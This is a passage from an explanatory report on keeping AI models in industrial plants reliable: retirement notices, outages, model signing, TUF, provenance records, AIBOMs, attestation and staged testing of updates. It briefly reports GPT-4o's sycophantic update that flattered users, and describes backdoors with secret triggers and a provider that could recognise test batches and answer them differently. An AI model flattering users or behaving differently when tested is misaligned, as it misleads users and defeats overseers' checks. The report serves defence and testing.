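CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of inputs, both when it builds the software and while the program runs. Before release, it tests every field with specific values instead of wildcards, and it tests every new pattern. It sends new files to successively larger groups of machines, pausing after each step to collect data. Customers can also choose where and when to install the files, and with that option a plant could have waited a day.

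The CrowdStrike crash was obvious, but a fault that triples a model's false alarms is easier to miss because the model keeps running. The pauses CrowdStrike has since added to its rollouts would catch such a fault only if someone were measuring false alarms.

### Hosted models that change overnight

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its ChatGPT assistant, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them specifically measured flattery. The small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its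 behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected users to find the change subtle.

No plant is known to have been harmed by the April update, but a maintenance assistant running it could agree with a technician who suggests the wrong cause for a vibration. A vendor that uses a model through OpenAI's programming interface (API) can usually choose a dated version that does not change, so the update would probably not have reached its customers. That protection lasts until OpenAI retires the dated version.

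### How much notice do providers give?

OpenAI and Microsoft publish schedules for retiring models, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* does the same for the Claude models. These are the terms in their most recent available policies:

| Provider | Notice or lifetime | Exceptions and details |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants | Previews may get only 2 weeks; safety or compliance concerns can shorten any period |
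| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Amazon and Google set their own dates on the platforms they run |
| Microsoft | Retirement 18 months after launch | Closed to new customers after 12 months; replacement ready to test about 90 days beforehand |

Actual notice can be shorter than the stated minimum. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, 2027. It gave no reason, and a developer complained on OpenAI's forum about a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI may no longer count these as generally available models. If it does, the notice was half its own minimum.

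OpenAI gives less notice when it retires models from the ChatGPT app than from the API. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13. According to OpenAI's help page, business customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are assistants that a customer sets up with its own instructions and files. An engineer at such a business who had built a custom GPT from pump manuals therefore had about nine weeks to test a replacement.

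Requests to an Anthropic model fail after the company retires it. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for the models it retired in July 2025, but every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. The company also publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after launch, so a vendor can plan before the formal notice arrives.

Sixty days is very little time for a plant that schedules its outages weeks ahead and tests software before installing it. The vendor has to adapt its product first, and the operator gets whatever time is left. The vendor may also have to change how its product works, not just the model name in a settings file. For example, Anthropic's newer models reject any non-default value for temperature, a setting developers used to make answers less random. A vendor that relied on it for repeatable answers has to find another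 way to get them.

Vendors that fine-tuned a model have a bigger problem, because OpenAI removes the fine-tuned version from its API together with the base model. From January 6, 2027, existing customers also can't start new fine-tuning jobs on the self-serve platform. A vendor that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on years of service records will lose that version on January 14 and won't be able to use the platform to fine-tune a newer model on the same records.

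### When supply stops

Governments can cut off a model without notice. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models, after the US Commerce Department barred it from providing them to any foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). Access returned about two and a half weeks later, when the government relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026). *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers of Mythos, including Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version in the meantime, but that the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

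Sanctions have already interrupted an industrial company's cloud services. In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams accounts. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. These were office tools, and the refinery had other ways to communicate, but a vendor could suspend a hosted model in the same way.

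Commercial disputes can affect customers who have no part in them. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool whose maker SpaceX had bought. Kitson's *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no confidence that SpaceX would keep to its terms. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026), a critical commentary, gives the proposed shutoff date as November 12, 75 days after the announcement, and says this was the longest notice the contract allowed. About a million people paid for Cursor. A plant could lose access to a model in the same way if a competitor of the model's maker bought the plant's maintenance software vendor.

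Outages are usually much shorter, but a backup can fail at the same time. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems within about three hours, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026). Claude's Sonnet model kept working while Opus returned errors. None of the companies gave a clear cause. The three services depend on some of the same cloud and network companies, so a shared fault is possible, but users of one service may also have rushed to the others and overloaded them. An operator that pays for a second hosted model as a backup should ask which companies both models depend on, or keep a simpler model on site.

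If a vendor becomes insolvent, a hosted model can stop because nobody pays for the servers. When the British IT company 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked data-centre customers for money to keep the machines running. An on-site model can keep working after its vendor closes, provided it doesn't need an online licence check, but its accuracy will drift without retraining. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of an AI vendor's bankruptcy stopping a plant. Contracts can require notice and continued supply, but they can't guarantee that an insolvent vendor will keep its servers running.

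### Running the plant without the model

CISA and its partners want any process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also tell operators to decide in advance how poor the model's output must become before the plant switches back, and to include in their emergency plans a way to bypass the model. For the water company, conventional automation means filling every tank overnight and starting the pumps at fixed levels, which costs more in electricity but needs no special skill.

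Running the pumps by hand is harder. If a technician needs an hour to reach each station and set its pumps, one round of all 40 stations takes 40 working hours, or nearly seven hours for a crew of six. The control room can start pumps remotely while SCADA still works, but somebody has to decide which pumps to start and when, instead of relying on the forecasting model.

Research on pilots suggests that judgement fades faster than physical skill. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots handled the aircraft fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. Running a waterworks leaves more time to think than flying does, but a water company should probably still worry more about whether staff know how full a tank should be on a hot Friday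 than about whether they can open a valve.

Experienced workers can make up for lost practice while they are still available. In March 2019, ransomware disabled computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, and some plants switched to manual operation. Retired workers came back to help colleagues who had never run production that way. The cause was an attack, but a plant that loses its vendor needs the same knowledge. In ten years, many of those retired workers will no longer be available.

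The agencies recommend training staff to check a model against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. They also recommend written procedures for operating without the model. The water company could go further and have staff plan the pumping without the forecasts on one ordinary day each month, then compare their plan with the model's the next morning. The model would keep running that day in case of trouble. The exercise would use some extra electricity, but it would show the company which stations nobody knows how to run without the model.

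## What do signatures and component lists prove about an update?

A signature lets an operator check who released a model update and whether anyone has changed the files since. It doesn't show that the update is safe, because the vendor may sign files that somebody has already tampered with, as SolarWinds did. Operators can also ask for build provenance, a signed record of how the vendor made the model, and for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured list of the models, datasets and software that went into it. These records help trace a problem, but they don't show how the model will behave.

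### Signing a model, step by step

The main open format for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers all the files in a release. Suppose the water company's vendor releases a demand model as three files: the weights, a configuration file with the scaling figures, and a description of the inputs. Signing and checking then take four steps:

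1. The vendor's signing program computes a hash of each file. Changing one digit in a file produces a completely different hash.
2. The program writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of every file.
3. The vendor signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
4. Before loading the model, the operator's software hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the vendor's public key. If anything differs, it should refuse to load the model.

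If an attacker changes the average flow in the configuration file from 600 to 500, the fourth step fails, but it would succeed if the vendor had signed only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through a model's templates, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent that attack.

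Checking a model's hash usually takes very little time. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing a 140-gigabyte model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read the model again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that ordinary processors are too slow to repeat the check at every stage of producing the largest models. Plants rarely have this problem. A demand model with two million weights, for example, takes up about 8 megabytes, which an office computer can hash in less than a second.

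Getting a genuine public key is harder. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs customers to download the model, the signature and the certificate that holds the public key from NVIDIA's catalogue service. An attacker who took over that service could replace all three, and the check would still succeed. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, complains that newer signing tools have given up on the problem of distributing keys, which the older PGP system at least tries to solve. An operator can avoid relying on the download service for the key by obtaining the vendor's certificate once, through a separate channel, and keeping its own copy.

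OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a service that lets vendors sign models without having to guard a long-lived key. The vendor's training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log helps expose a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name, but someone at the company must monitor the log.

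Model publishers are further along in signing models than users are in checking the signatures. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. In OpenSSF's July podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's AI work, said that the upload software of Kaggle, a data-science site, also signs models and that Kaggle checks the signatures. He hoped that toolkits such as PyTorch would one day check a signature before loading a model. Kliukovkin likewise found that checking at the point of use was still manual. Sigstore's signing tool was still labelled "alpha", meaning early development, in *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). There seems to be no public count of industrial vendors that sign their models.

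### Old versions, missing versions and stolen keys

Kliukovkin points out that any file the vendor has ever signed will pass the signature check. If the vendor fixes a model that forecasts badly in heatwaves, an attacker who controls the download server can keep sending the old model, whose signature is still valid. Security engineers call this a rollback attack, although operators also use "rollback" for deliberately returning to a version that works. The attacker can also pretend that no new version exists (a freeze attack), or steal the vendor's key and sign any file.

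The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification dating back to 2009, addresses each of these attacks. The vendor gives every signed list of files a version number, and the plant's update software records the highest number it has received and rejects anything lower. Each list also has an expiry date, and an automated process at the vendor regularly signs a fresh statement of what is current. An attacker can still block an update by withholding new versions, but the last statement will then expire and the software will report a problem.

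To limit the damage from a stolen key, TUF divides the signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Where the vendor should keep the key |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that the other roles may use | Offline and very secure |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the model files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current file lists | Often online |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is current | Online, because it signs automatically |

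A thief who steals only the timestamp key can't approve a new model. The vendor can also require several signatures for one role. If each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, requiring signatures from two of three keys instead of a single key reduces the chance that an attacker can approve a model from 2% to about 0.12%. This assumes that the thefts are independent, so it doesn't hold if all three keys are on the same server.

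The snapshot role prevents an attacker from combining genuine files that don't belong together. Without it, if the vendor ships weights and scaling figures as separate packages, an attacker could pair the new weights with the old scaling figures. The forecasts would then be wrong even though both signatures were valid.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular timestamp signatures by far the most controversial part of TUF's design, because they address a fairly narrow threat. They also create work because a broken signing process at the vendor sets off warnings at every customer. For a plant, the warning is probably worth having, but it should lead to a phone call rather than a shutdown. TUF leaves the choice of response to the software that uses it.

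An operator also needs to be able to return to an earlier version despite the protection against old ones. The vendor can allow this by signing a new list, with a higher version number, that names the old files. This takes time and depends on the vendor, so the operator should also keep its own copy of the last version that worked and a way to load it.

### Plants with no internet connection

*Offline Updates* (Oster and Wise, 2021) adapts these checks for devices that never connect to an update server, and mentions industrial automation as one use. The design extends Uptane, a relative of TUF first developed for cars. The vendor puts the files and the signed lists on a USB stick or similar storage. The device checks that the lists have enough signatures, haven't expired, and don't have lower version numbers than those it has already received. It installs nothing if it can't determine which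 file is meant for it.

The device needs a trustworthy clock to enforce expiry dates, because anyone who can set the clock back can make it accept an expired update. The device also can't learn that the vendor has withdrawn a version until somebody brings it a newer list. If the vendor finds a fault on June 10 in a model whose list expires on June 30, a pumping station with no connection will accept the faulty model for another 20 days. A shorter expiry period reduces this risk but requires more trips to deliver new lists. Oster and Wise suggest that two weeks could suit technicians who often download updates, while users who update less promptly might need a year or more.

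The water company could check each release on a connected office computer, but each station should check it again, since someone could alter the stick on the way. Commercial software for offline checks already exists. A Foundries.io manual page, also called *Offline Updates*, describes bundles that carry TUF's signed lists with the software. Sigstore's usual check needs a connection to its public services, so Kliukovkin recommends ordinary keys or certificates for isolated sites.

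### Records of how the vendor built the model

Signatures and TUF don't help if an attacker changed the model before the vendor signed it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (2025), guidance that the Australian government issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, warns that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication.

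Build provenance, a record of how an update was built, extends the check into the vendor's own systems. Vendors commonly write these records in a format from the open-source project in-toto. A related framework, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), grades how hard the records are to forge. At its lowest level, a record only has to exist. At higher levels, the build system signs the record and keeps the signing key away from the people whose code it runs.

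For the demand model, the record might contain the hashes of the weights and training data, the version of the training program, and the identity of the server that ran it. The water company could then refuse any weights that did not come from that server. This would stop an attacker who stole a release manager's password and uploaded a model trained elsewhere, but not one who altered the flow readings before training, because the record would correctly give the hash of the altered data. An attacker who controls the training server can create a genuine record for a bad model, much as the tampered Ultralytics release in 2024 came with genuine records.

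Provenance is also hard to introduce. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among ten practitioners from eight companies. Many were unsure how to interpret the SLSA levels, and they found it hard to manage the keys and the volume of records. The sample is small, but their companies actively work on software security, so a small industrial vendor would probably have more difficulty.

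### Why training again gives different weights

With ordinary software, a customer can sometimes check the vendor's account by rebuilding the product from its source code and comparing hashes. More than 96% of packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, pass this test. The joint guidance recommends reproducible builds for AI models too.

A repeated training run rarely gives identical weights. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order. The vendor can record and repeat those choices, but rounding causes further differences. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds each sum of 100.4 back to 100 and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding the 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors do many additions at once and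 may combine the results in a different order on each run. Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are tiny, but they can grow over thousands of training steps.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) concludes that a hash can't show whether a model came from the training procedure described in its records. An auditor could instead train a second model and compare its forecasts with the original's, but this would miss a backdoor that changes only rare forecasts. Small models are an exception, because a vendor can often repeat the training of a small demand model exactly by using one ordinary processor, fixed random numbers and the same software versions. An operator that wants this check should ask for it before the vendor designs its training system.

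Repeating the conversion of a finished model is easier than repeating its training. Vendors often convert models by quantizing them, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so the model fits on a smaller computer. A signature on the original doesn't cover the converted file. If the vendor signs the converted file too, the customer knows who released it but not whether it was made from the original.

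*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded all the information needed to repeat the conversion exactly, although the original weights and calibration data seemed obtainable for about three quarters of them. The missing information can be small. For four models from one publisher, Liu and Tsai worked out a compiler setting that affects rounding and the number format used for each part of the model. They could then reproduce seven of eight files exactly on a standard PC processor and five of eight on an ARM processor. A vendor could publish both details with almost no effort.

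### What an AIBOM contains

A bill of materials for ordinary software lists its components so that customers can find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AIBOM adds the model and its data. A useful one for the water company's model might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Supplier, version 14, hash of the weights | Check that the list belongs to the file it received |
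| Base model | Name and version of a public forecasting model | Find out whether a problem with that model affects the plant |
| Training data | Flow readings from January 2024 to September 2026; an outside weather feed | Notice that the data include months when a meter was faulty |
| Data preparation | Average flow 500, standard deviation 80 | Use the same scaling in its own program |
| Software | Libraries and their versions | Compare them with published security flaws |
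| Test results and limits | Average error 4%; no tests above 35°C | Decide what to test before a hot summer |

The two formats in common use are CycloneDX, which has supported machine-learning models since 2023, and SPDX, which added sections for AI and datasets in 2024. SPDX has fields for data preparation and for the decision threshold behind a test result, so a vendor could use it to report the kind of change that tripled the false alarms in the pump example. But most of the descriptive fields are optional, so a vendor can produce a valid file with very little in it.

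Governments are trying to agree on what such a list should contain. In 2025, the G7's cybersecurity working group published a shared vision for AI bills of materials (AIBOMs). G7 papers don't bind vendors, though they can influence national rules and buyers' requirements. In their joint guidance, Australia and its partners also tell organisations to require an AIBOM and keep it up to date.

### How far can an operator rely on the list?

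There is little direct evidence on the accuracy of AIBOMs, and none of it seems to cover industrial vendors. The evidence on public models is discouraging. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model descriptions on Hugging Face and reported in 2024 that the sections a plant would need most, on evaluation and limitations, were often missing.

A description can also be correct but too vague to use. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce all 23 quantized versions of one small language model from the publisher's files and the format named for each version. They reproduced none this way, but all 23 when they used the exact format of each part of the model. Only 19 of the 198 collections they examined named the release of the conversion software.

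A complete component list is difficult to produce partly because AI software has so many components. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects, which together depended on 11,508 software packages. No vendor could maintain a list that long by hand. A simple forecasting model needs far fewer packages, so its vendor has less excuse for an incomplete list.

Batzolis and colleagues raise two objections: somebody can forge an AIBOM, and a very detailed one can reveal information that helps an attacker. Signing the AIBOM and including the hash of the weights prevents an outsider from swapping the list, but a dishonest or careless vendor can still sign a false one. OpenSSF's Maruseac hopes to reduce errors by generating AIBOMs automatically from signed provenance, so that nobody has to reconstruct the training process from spreadsheets. These AIBOMs would still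 be wrong if the provenance were wrong. But even when a signed statement is false, the operator at least has a specific claim to hold the vendor to.

A list of library versions can help attackers by showing them which known flaws to try. Keeping the list secret gives limited protection, though, since attackers can try common flaws anyway, and an operator without the list may not know that it needs a patch. The vendor can give the list to customers in confidence instead of publishing it. The same arrangement helps protect trade secrets. A vendor that does not want competitors to know which data it bought can name the type of data and the dates it covers, and provide a hash of the dataset. In a later dispute, an independent auditor can use the hash to check which data the vendor used. The operator gets less information this way, but it can still ask whether a particular faulty feed went into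 its model.

Even an imperfect list saves time after an incident. If a weather data supplier announces that somebody tampered with its data, the water company can immediately check whether its model used that supplier's data. A vendor with good records can find every model trained on the tampered data, using a tool such as OpenSSF's GUAC. Without records, the vendor would have to rely on its engineers' memories.

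### When there is no file to check

A customer who uses a model hosted by the provider receives its outputs but not its weights. Even if the provider publishes a signed manifest and a perfect AIBOM, the customer can't hash the weights that produced a given forecast.

Attestation of the serving computer can partly fill this gap. The customer sends a random number to the server. A protected part of the processor measures the running software, then signs the measurement and the random number with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If the measured software also hashes the weights as it loads them, the signed statement can include that hash. The customer compares this hash with that of the version it approved, so the provider never has to reveal the weights. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old statement.

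A successful check shows that a genuine chip was running the approved software and weights at that moment. For the check to cover the answers too, the customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the protected part of that same computer. Otherwise the provider could attest one machine and answer from another. A successful check also doesn't rule out a backdoor in the approved model. The hardware has weaknesses too. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers and forge attestations. It requires physical access to the server, which is difficult for an outsider to get but not for the host's staff. Some cloud companies rent out servers that support attestation, but the vendor has to build it into its product, and an operator can't add it later.

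Operators can also resend saved inputs each week and compare the outputs, which needs no help from the provider and will reveal almost any retraining of a forecasting model. Differences in the last decimal places may only mean that the provider has moved the model to other hardware. For language models, Irena Gao and colleagues used a statistical comparison in 2024 to test 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from Meta's published weights. They could do this because the weights are public, whereas an operator with a closed model can only compare today's answers with earlier ones.

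A change in a model's answers doesn't show what caused it. In a 2023 test, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the newer version being less responsive to requests to reason step by step, so its knowledge of prime numbers may not have changed much.

Unchanged answers are weak evidence that a model is safe. If hidden behaviour affects one input in 10,000, a random set of 500 test inputs has about a 5% chance of including one that reveals it. Resending the same 500 every week doesn't raise that chance, and reaching 95% would take about 30,000 different inputs. Even that many wouldn't reveal a backdoor with a secret trigger, of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues described. A dishonest provider could also recognise a batch that arrives every Monday and answer it with the old model. The water company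 can make this harder by sending its test inputs at irregular times, mixed in with its ordinary requests.

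## How should a plant test and introduce a new version?

A plant should first run a new version where it can do no harm, then let it affect one unit, and only then install it everywhere. Signatures and component lists don't show how a model behaves, so the plant has to test it. Tests can miss rare faults and can't rule out a backdoor, so the plant also needs limits that still work when the model is wrong.

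### Eight steps for one update

Suppose the water company receives version 15 of its demand model. The times below are rough estimates for a company with a few engineers.

| Step | What it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarantine: open the release on an isolated computer | Malicious code that runs when the file loads | A spare computer and an hour |
| 2. Verify the signature, hashes and component list | Altered, missing or mismatched files | Minutes, once the company has the vendor's key |
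| 3. Replay recorded plant data | Worse forecasts at one station or in one kind of weather | Two days, plus the work of keeping good records |
| 4. Test with hardware in the loop | Wrong units, late answers, bad handling of missing forecasts | A week, a spare PLC and a simulated station |
| 5. Run in shadow beside the old version | Trouble with this season's data | Two weeks' delay and someone to compare results |
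| 6. Release to one station | Effects that appear only when pumps follow the forecasts | A week of close attention |
| 7. Widen to 5 stations, then 15, then 40 | Faults at unusual stations | Two weeks with two versions in use |
| 8. Keep the old version ready | Nothing by itself, but it shortens any trouble | Very little storage, and occasional practice |

The order follows advice from CISA and its partners to test first on equipment set aside for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production. The steps take six to seven weeks. The vendor releases a version every month, so the company would have to skip every other release or shorten some steps.

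Patching rules for industrial systems already separate the vendor's approval from the operator's. The International Electrotechnical Commission's technical report *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (IEC 62443-2-3, 2015) calls a patch "approved" when it has passed the supplier's tests, "authorized" when the plant releases it under its own standards, normally after internal testing, and "installed" only after that. Automatic promotion, the default in AWS's SiteWise, skips the operator's authorization. IEC also wants plants to test in a way that accurately reflects the production environment, and to update their records of installed and authorized versions at least once a quarter.

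IEC wrote these rules for software, but they suit models too. Operators should keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's copy of the supply-chain guidance from Australia and its partners. For each version, the water company could record the hash, the scaling figures, the test results and the stations that use it. The registry protects the plant only if the program that loads models rejects any unregistered version.

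### Replaying the plant's history

In a replay, engineers give the new version the readings that were available at midnight on some past day and compare its forecast with how much water customers went on to use. They repeat this for every day on record and every station. They should score each station separately, as well as hot days, holidays and burst mains. To test how it handles faults that have never happened at the plant, they can alter a copy of the records, for example by freezing a flow meter's reading at one value for six hours.

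Test results will look too good if the vendor trained the model on the days used in the test. The company can avoid this by testing on data it has never sent the vendor. Withholding data leaves the vendor less to train on, so the company should hold back a few weeks from each season instead of a whole summer.

Someone may also have tampered with the records. NCSC-NZ warns that a comparison is invalid if the reference data are poisoned. The company could keep a read-only copy of its test data and check it against data the model's vendor never handles. For example, the flows into the 40 stations should add up to roughly what the treatment works sent out.

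### Hardware, shadow running and the first station

Recorded data don't react to the model, so a replay can't show what happens when the pumps follow a bad forecast. For a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real PLC of the type used at the stations to a computer that simulates the tank, pumps and sensors. They can then withhold a forecast, send it two hours late, or send it in litres a second instead of cubic metres an hour, and watch what the PLC does. CISA and its partners note that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't need modelling. Both setups test only the problems that someone thought to simulate.

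In shadow running, the new version processes live data, but nothing acts on its output. This reveals frequent problems quickly. If the new version of the pump-fault model gives 12 false alarms a day instead of 4, it will produce about 168 in two weeks instead of 56, an obvious increase. Shadow running is much weaker on rare events. If one pump fails each week, a two-week run includes only two failures, and a version that misses one failure in five still has a 64% chance of detecting both. Replaying old failures is the better test of what a model misses.

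Shadow running is also less informative for a model that writes setpoints. The old version still controls the process, so the test doesn't show how the process would respond to the new version's setpoints or how the new version would then adjust them. With a hosted model, the operator can run two versions side by side only if the provider offers both at once.

The first station to use the new version should have plenty of spare water and someone nearby who can take over. The next group should include the unusual stations, such as the one with the old type of pump. Suppose a fault has a 5% chance of appearing at any given station in any given week. A one-week trial at one station would probably not reveal it. After successive groups of 1, 5 and 15 stations have each run the new version for a week, the company has 21 station-weeks of experience and a 66% chance of having seen the fault.

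Some faults appear only at full scale. In the earlier example, pumps that all start at once need more water than the treatment works can supply. Each pump needs 500 cubic metres an hour and the works can deliver 15,000, so a release to 15 stations would go smoothly, but a shortage would begin at the 31st pump. Engineers have to find such a problem by calculation, because a staged release will show it only once it is happening.

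The company should practise a rollback on the test rig, with the old scaling figures as well as the old weights, since a backup that nobody has loaded may not work. A rollback doesn't reverse what has already happened in the plant. If engineers restore the old model at 9 a.m., the tank will still be short of water. With demand at 600 cubic metres an hour and the pump delivering 500, its level will keep falling until demand drops.

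### What does a clean test prove?

Suppose the engineers run 3,000 independent trials and the model fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^3,000

The chance of passing all 3,000 trials is 5% when the failure rate, p, is just under 0.1%. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit when there are no failures. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

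Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high. The company uses 40 forecasts a day, or 14,600 a year, so a model that passed this test could produce about 15 bad forecasts a year.

Independent trials are also hard to get. A year of records contains those 14,600 forecasts, but a hot day raises demand at all 40 stations together, so the year is closer to 365 independent trials. With 365 clean trials, the limit is about 0.8%. Collecting 3,000 independent days would take more than eight years, and by then the pumps, customers and model would all have changed.

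The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the records include 12 days above 35°C and the model did well on all of them, it could still fail on as many as 22% of such days. An engineer who reports only the overall figure would give the control room false confidence in how the model will perform during a heatwave.

This calculation doesn't cover a trigger that an attacker chose and the test didn't include. It assumes that failures happen by accident at a fixed rate, but an attacker decides when the trigger appears. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, so the plant has to limit the damage a wrong answer can cause.

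### Limits that hold when the model is wrong

The controls in this part work whether an attacker, a careless vendor or a broken meter caused the bad output. They must run in programs and equipment that the model's vendor can't update, or one compromised release could remove them too.

In the earlier attack, the model forecasts 450 cubic metres an hour instead of 600, and the tank starts the morning with 3,200 cubic metres instead of 4,100. For each control, the table shows how much water a tank would hold at noon if that control were the only one in place and the same attack hit all 40 stations.

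| Control | Water in each tank at noon (cubic metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 (empty from 11:20) |
| PLC starts the pump when the tank reaches its reserve of 500 | About 160 |
| Forecast can't fall more than 10% in a day | 140 |
| Hourly comparison of the tank level with the forecast; pumps start at 7 a.m. | About 1,475 |

**Limits on the output and its rate of change.** If yesterday's forecast was 600, a 10% limit raises today's false figure from 450 to 540. The schedule then puts 3,740 cubic metres in the tank, and customers use 3,600. But an attacker who cuts the forecast by 10% a day can bring it down to 437 after three days, lower than in the original attack. The company should therefore measure the 10% from recent metered demand, not from the model's last forecast. It should also let forecasts rise more freely than they fall. Otherwise, a heatwave that raises demand by 20% overnight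 would leave the tank as short as the attack would. Keeping the tank fuller than necessary uses extra electricity, and the water may lose some of its chlorine if it stands too long, but customers do not run out of water.

**Comparison with a simple physical model.** A tank obeys an equation that needs no training:

water now = water an hour ago + water pumped in − water used

With the pumps off, the tank should lose 450 cubic metres between 6 and 7 a.m. according to the false forecast, but it loses 600. In a tank with a floor area of 1,000 square metres, that is a 15-centimetre difference in water level, which an ordinary level gauge can easily detect. If the pumps start at 7 a.m., even the overloaded treatment works can keep every tank well above its reserve. This control does much better than the others because it acts more than four hours before the tank would run out. However, it depends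 on the level gauge, so an attacker who can also falsify that reading could defeat it.

An **independent safety instrumented system**, where a station has one, can override the schedule to stop a pump that is running dry or shut off a main when the pressure gets too high. It may not respond to a low tank, or to a schedule that starts and stops a pump ten times an hour, which can wear out the motor. A fixed minimum running time in the PLC would prevent such frequent cycling.

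CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and nobody outside has standing access to the OT network. A data diode enforces this with hardware that can carry data only one way. This suits a maintenance model whose advice staff read on the office network. The demand model's forecasts have to return to the OT network, so the company needs a second, very narrow route. Forty stations need 24 hourly figures each, or 960 numbers a day. A small program can check that it has received exactly 960 numbers within the permitted range and discard everything else. An attacker could then send false forecasts but not malicious code. Staff would have to carry new model versions into the OT network by hand or keep them outside it.

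The barrier also fails if people bypass it. Lee (2026) warns in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* that staff and contractors often breach isolated networks for convenience, and that temporary connections tend to become semi-permanent. Shortcuts can get around data diodes too. Lee works for Cisco Talos, whose parent company sells firewalls as an alternative, but the warning is plausible because modems are sometimes left behind after repairs.

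The thresholds that CISA and its partners recommend for returning to conventional control need to be set carefully. Suppose daily forecasting errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4%, and a station stops using the model whenever the forecast is more than 10% too low. That would happen by chance on 0.6% of days at each station, so 40 stations would produce a false alarm about every four days. Staff would soon raise the threshold or switch it off. A better rule might require large errors at several stations on the same day, which a bad update would probably cause. A person should decide when to return to the model, so that the plant doesn't keep switching back and forth.

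The plant should fall back on simple automation where it can, because few companies can run by hand for long. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

Even with all these controls, a patient attacker could keep the forecast 9% too low for months. The forecast would stay within its limits, but each tank would hold 176 cubic metres at noon instead of 500. The shortfall would matter only if there were a large fire or a burst main. The hourly comparison could detect the error if its tolerance is tight enough, and so could an employee who plots forecasts against metered demand once a month and asks why the forecasts are consistently low.

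### How fast should a plant install updates?

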